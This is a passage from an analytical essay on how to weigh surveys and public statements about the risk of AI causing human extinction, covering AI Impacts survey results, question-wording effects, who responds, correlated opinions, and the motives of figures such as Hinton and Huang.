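AI Impacts has asked far more people, though each spent only minutes on the question. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, it surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and received 352, 738 and 2,778 replies. The median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, was 5% in all three surveys.

That steadiness is surprising because the researchers' timelines changed a lot. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which fell on either side of ChatGPT's release, their median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. If they thought an earlier arrival was more dangerous, their estimate of the risk should have gone up. They may have believed that timing doesn't affect the eventual risk, or they may not have considered the two questions together. The median can also stay the same while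 opinions change. People like round numbers, and if many respondents answer exactly 5%, many others can raise their estimates before the median reaches the next popular answer.

#### The effect of wording

In 2023, AI Impacts gave different respondents different versions of the extinction question. The median answer was 5% when the question asked about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and 10% when it asked about the same outcome caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. Loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause that outcome, so its probability can't be higher than that of the outcome overall. Mentioning a specific cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine.

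Timeline questions have the same problem, only worse. Two questions described nearly the same state of the world, but the researchers' answers were decades apart. Their median date was 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for machines that can do every *occupation* better and more cheaply.

The largest wording effect was among the public, whose estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the tournament's organisers asked for odds ("1 in ...") instead of a percentage. The examples shown beside the question may have caused some of this, since people who have just read about very rare events tend to give small numbers. An employee of the institute thought the effect would be weaker among experts and superforecasters, but nobody had tested them. A reader replied that it could be a thousand times weaker and still matter enormously.

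Vaguely defined outcomes add to the problem. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, finds the phrase in his title grimly funny and asks what else is similarly bad. Respondents have to decide that for themselves, and AI Impacts' wording, "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", leaves nearly as much room for interpretation.

So if a survey's median answer is 5%, the true average opinion among AI researchers could still be 2% or 10%. They could think the risk negligible as a group only if the people who answered are very unlike those who didn't.

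### Who answers, and who listens to whom

The experts who give estimates might be more worried about AI than experts in general. About 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 replied, and someone who finds the subject silly has less reason to reply. The tournament had a similar problem. About 42% of its experts had been to a meeting of effective altruists, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that movement has promoted concern about AI for years.

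Estimates rise with involvement in AI safety. Published AI researchers give a median of 5%. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in the AI safety and existential risk communities gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. This second group may know more about the danger, or its members may have joined because they were already worried. Both are surely true to some extent, but the survey figures don't show how much each matters. In the tournament, people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and engineered diseases. Judging those risks takes quite different knowledge, which hints that temperament affects the estimates.

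Deference is harder to spot. A biology expert in the tournament admitted on Astral Codex Ten that on AI questions he "just went with what everyone else was predicting". This was sensible, but it means one of the expert forecasts copied others. The same thing happens when Hinton comes away terrified from Paul Christiano's talks.

The cost of copying can be calculated. If *n* people's errors have a correlation of *ρ* with one another, their average is only as reliable as that of

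*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent people. With a correlation of 0.3, the 59 leaders are worth about three independent opinions. More people hardly help, since 2,778 with the same correlation would also be worth about three. The researchers who answered AI Impacts are scattered over many countries and mostly don't discuss extinction with each other, so their correlation is probably lower. At 0.05 they would be worth about 20. That is a reason to take their 5% seriously even though most of them have thought about the problem much less than the 59 have.

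### Motives

Hinton says that Huang "wants to sell more chips", and NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call* reports that Hinton also thinks many companies are afraid to contradict Huang because President Trump listens to him. Huang suspects people who predict disaster of "ulterior reasons", such as politics or a wish for attention. Attack of the Fanboy's *What did Jensen Huang say about AI ending the world by 2030?* reports his response about his own interests: Nvidia's success depends on people using AI safely. That argument holds for ordinary accidents but is weaker for extinction, because everyone would suffer the harm while Nvidia collects most of the profit from selling chips faster.

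A statement is weaker evidence when the speaker has a motive to make it, though it may still be true, because the speaker would probably have made it anyway. If the head of a chip company has a 95% chance of calling the risk negligible when it is, and an 85% chance of doing so when it isn't, his statement has a likelihood ratio of only 1.1.

The same reasoning applies to alarm from AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public in September 2026, and NDTV's *You Have A Tiger Cub For A Pet* reports the investor Michael Burry's theory that frightening stories about powerful AI raise the share price. This is possible, though telling investors that a product might kill them could also put them off. Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned of "existential risks to humanity", but that doesn't help settle the question, since lawyers list every conceivable danger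 in such documents to protect the company from lawsuits. Burry's other theory is that progress has slowed and companies want an excuse. METR's finding that Anthropic was speeding up counts against this, at least for Anthropic.

Hinton distrusts the companies too. He says they claim to want regulation but object to any specific rule someone proposes. Outsiders can therefore watch for whether a company supports a specific, expensive rule, which would cost it far more than giving an interview.

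People who leave AI companies are somewhat better witnesses than people who stay. Hinton gave up his job at Google to speak freely, and Portfolio's *Vérfagyasztó figyelmeztetés a Nobel-díjas tudóstól* (2026) reports that he feels a duty to use his whole scientific reputation to warn people. But the warnings have also made him far more famous, and after putting his reputation behind them, he would find it hard to say he had been wrong.

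Forecasters also have reputations to protect, which gives them a reason to favour low numbers. Someone who puts the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 20% will look foolish to many people if humanity survives, even though her own forecast made survival the likelier outcome. Someone who says 0.1% doesn't run that risk, because if extinction happens nobody will be left to criticise her. Among people who work on AI safety, the pressure can favour higher numbers, because a colleague who says 0.1% is implying that their careers are a waste of time.
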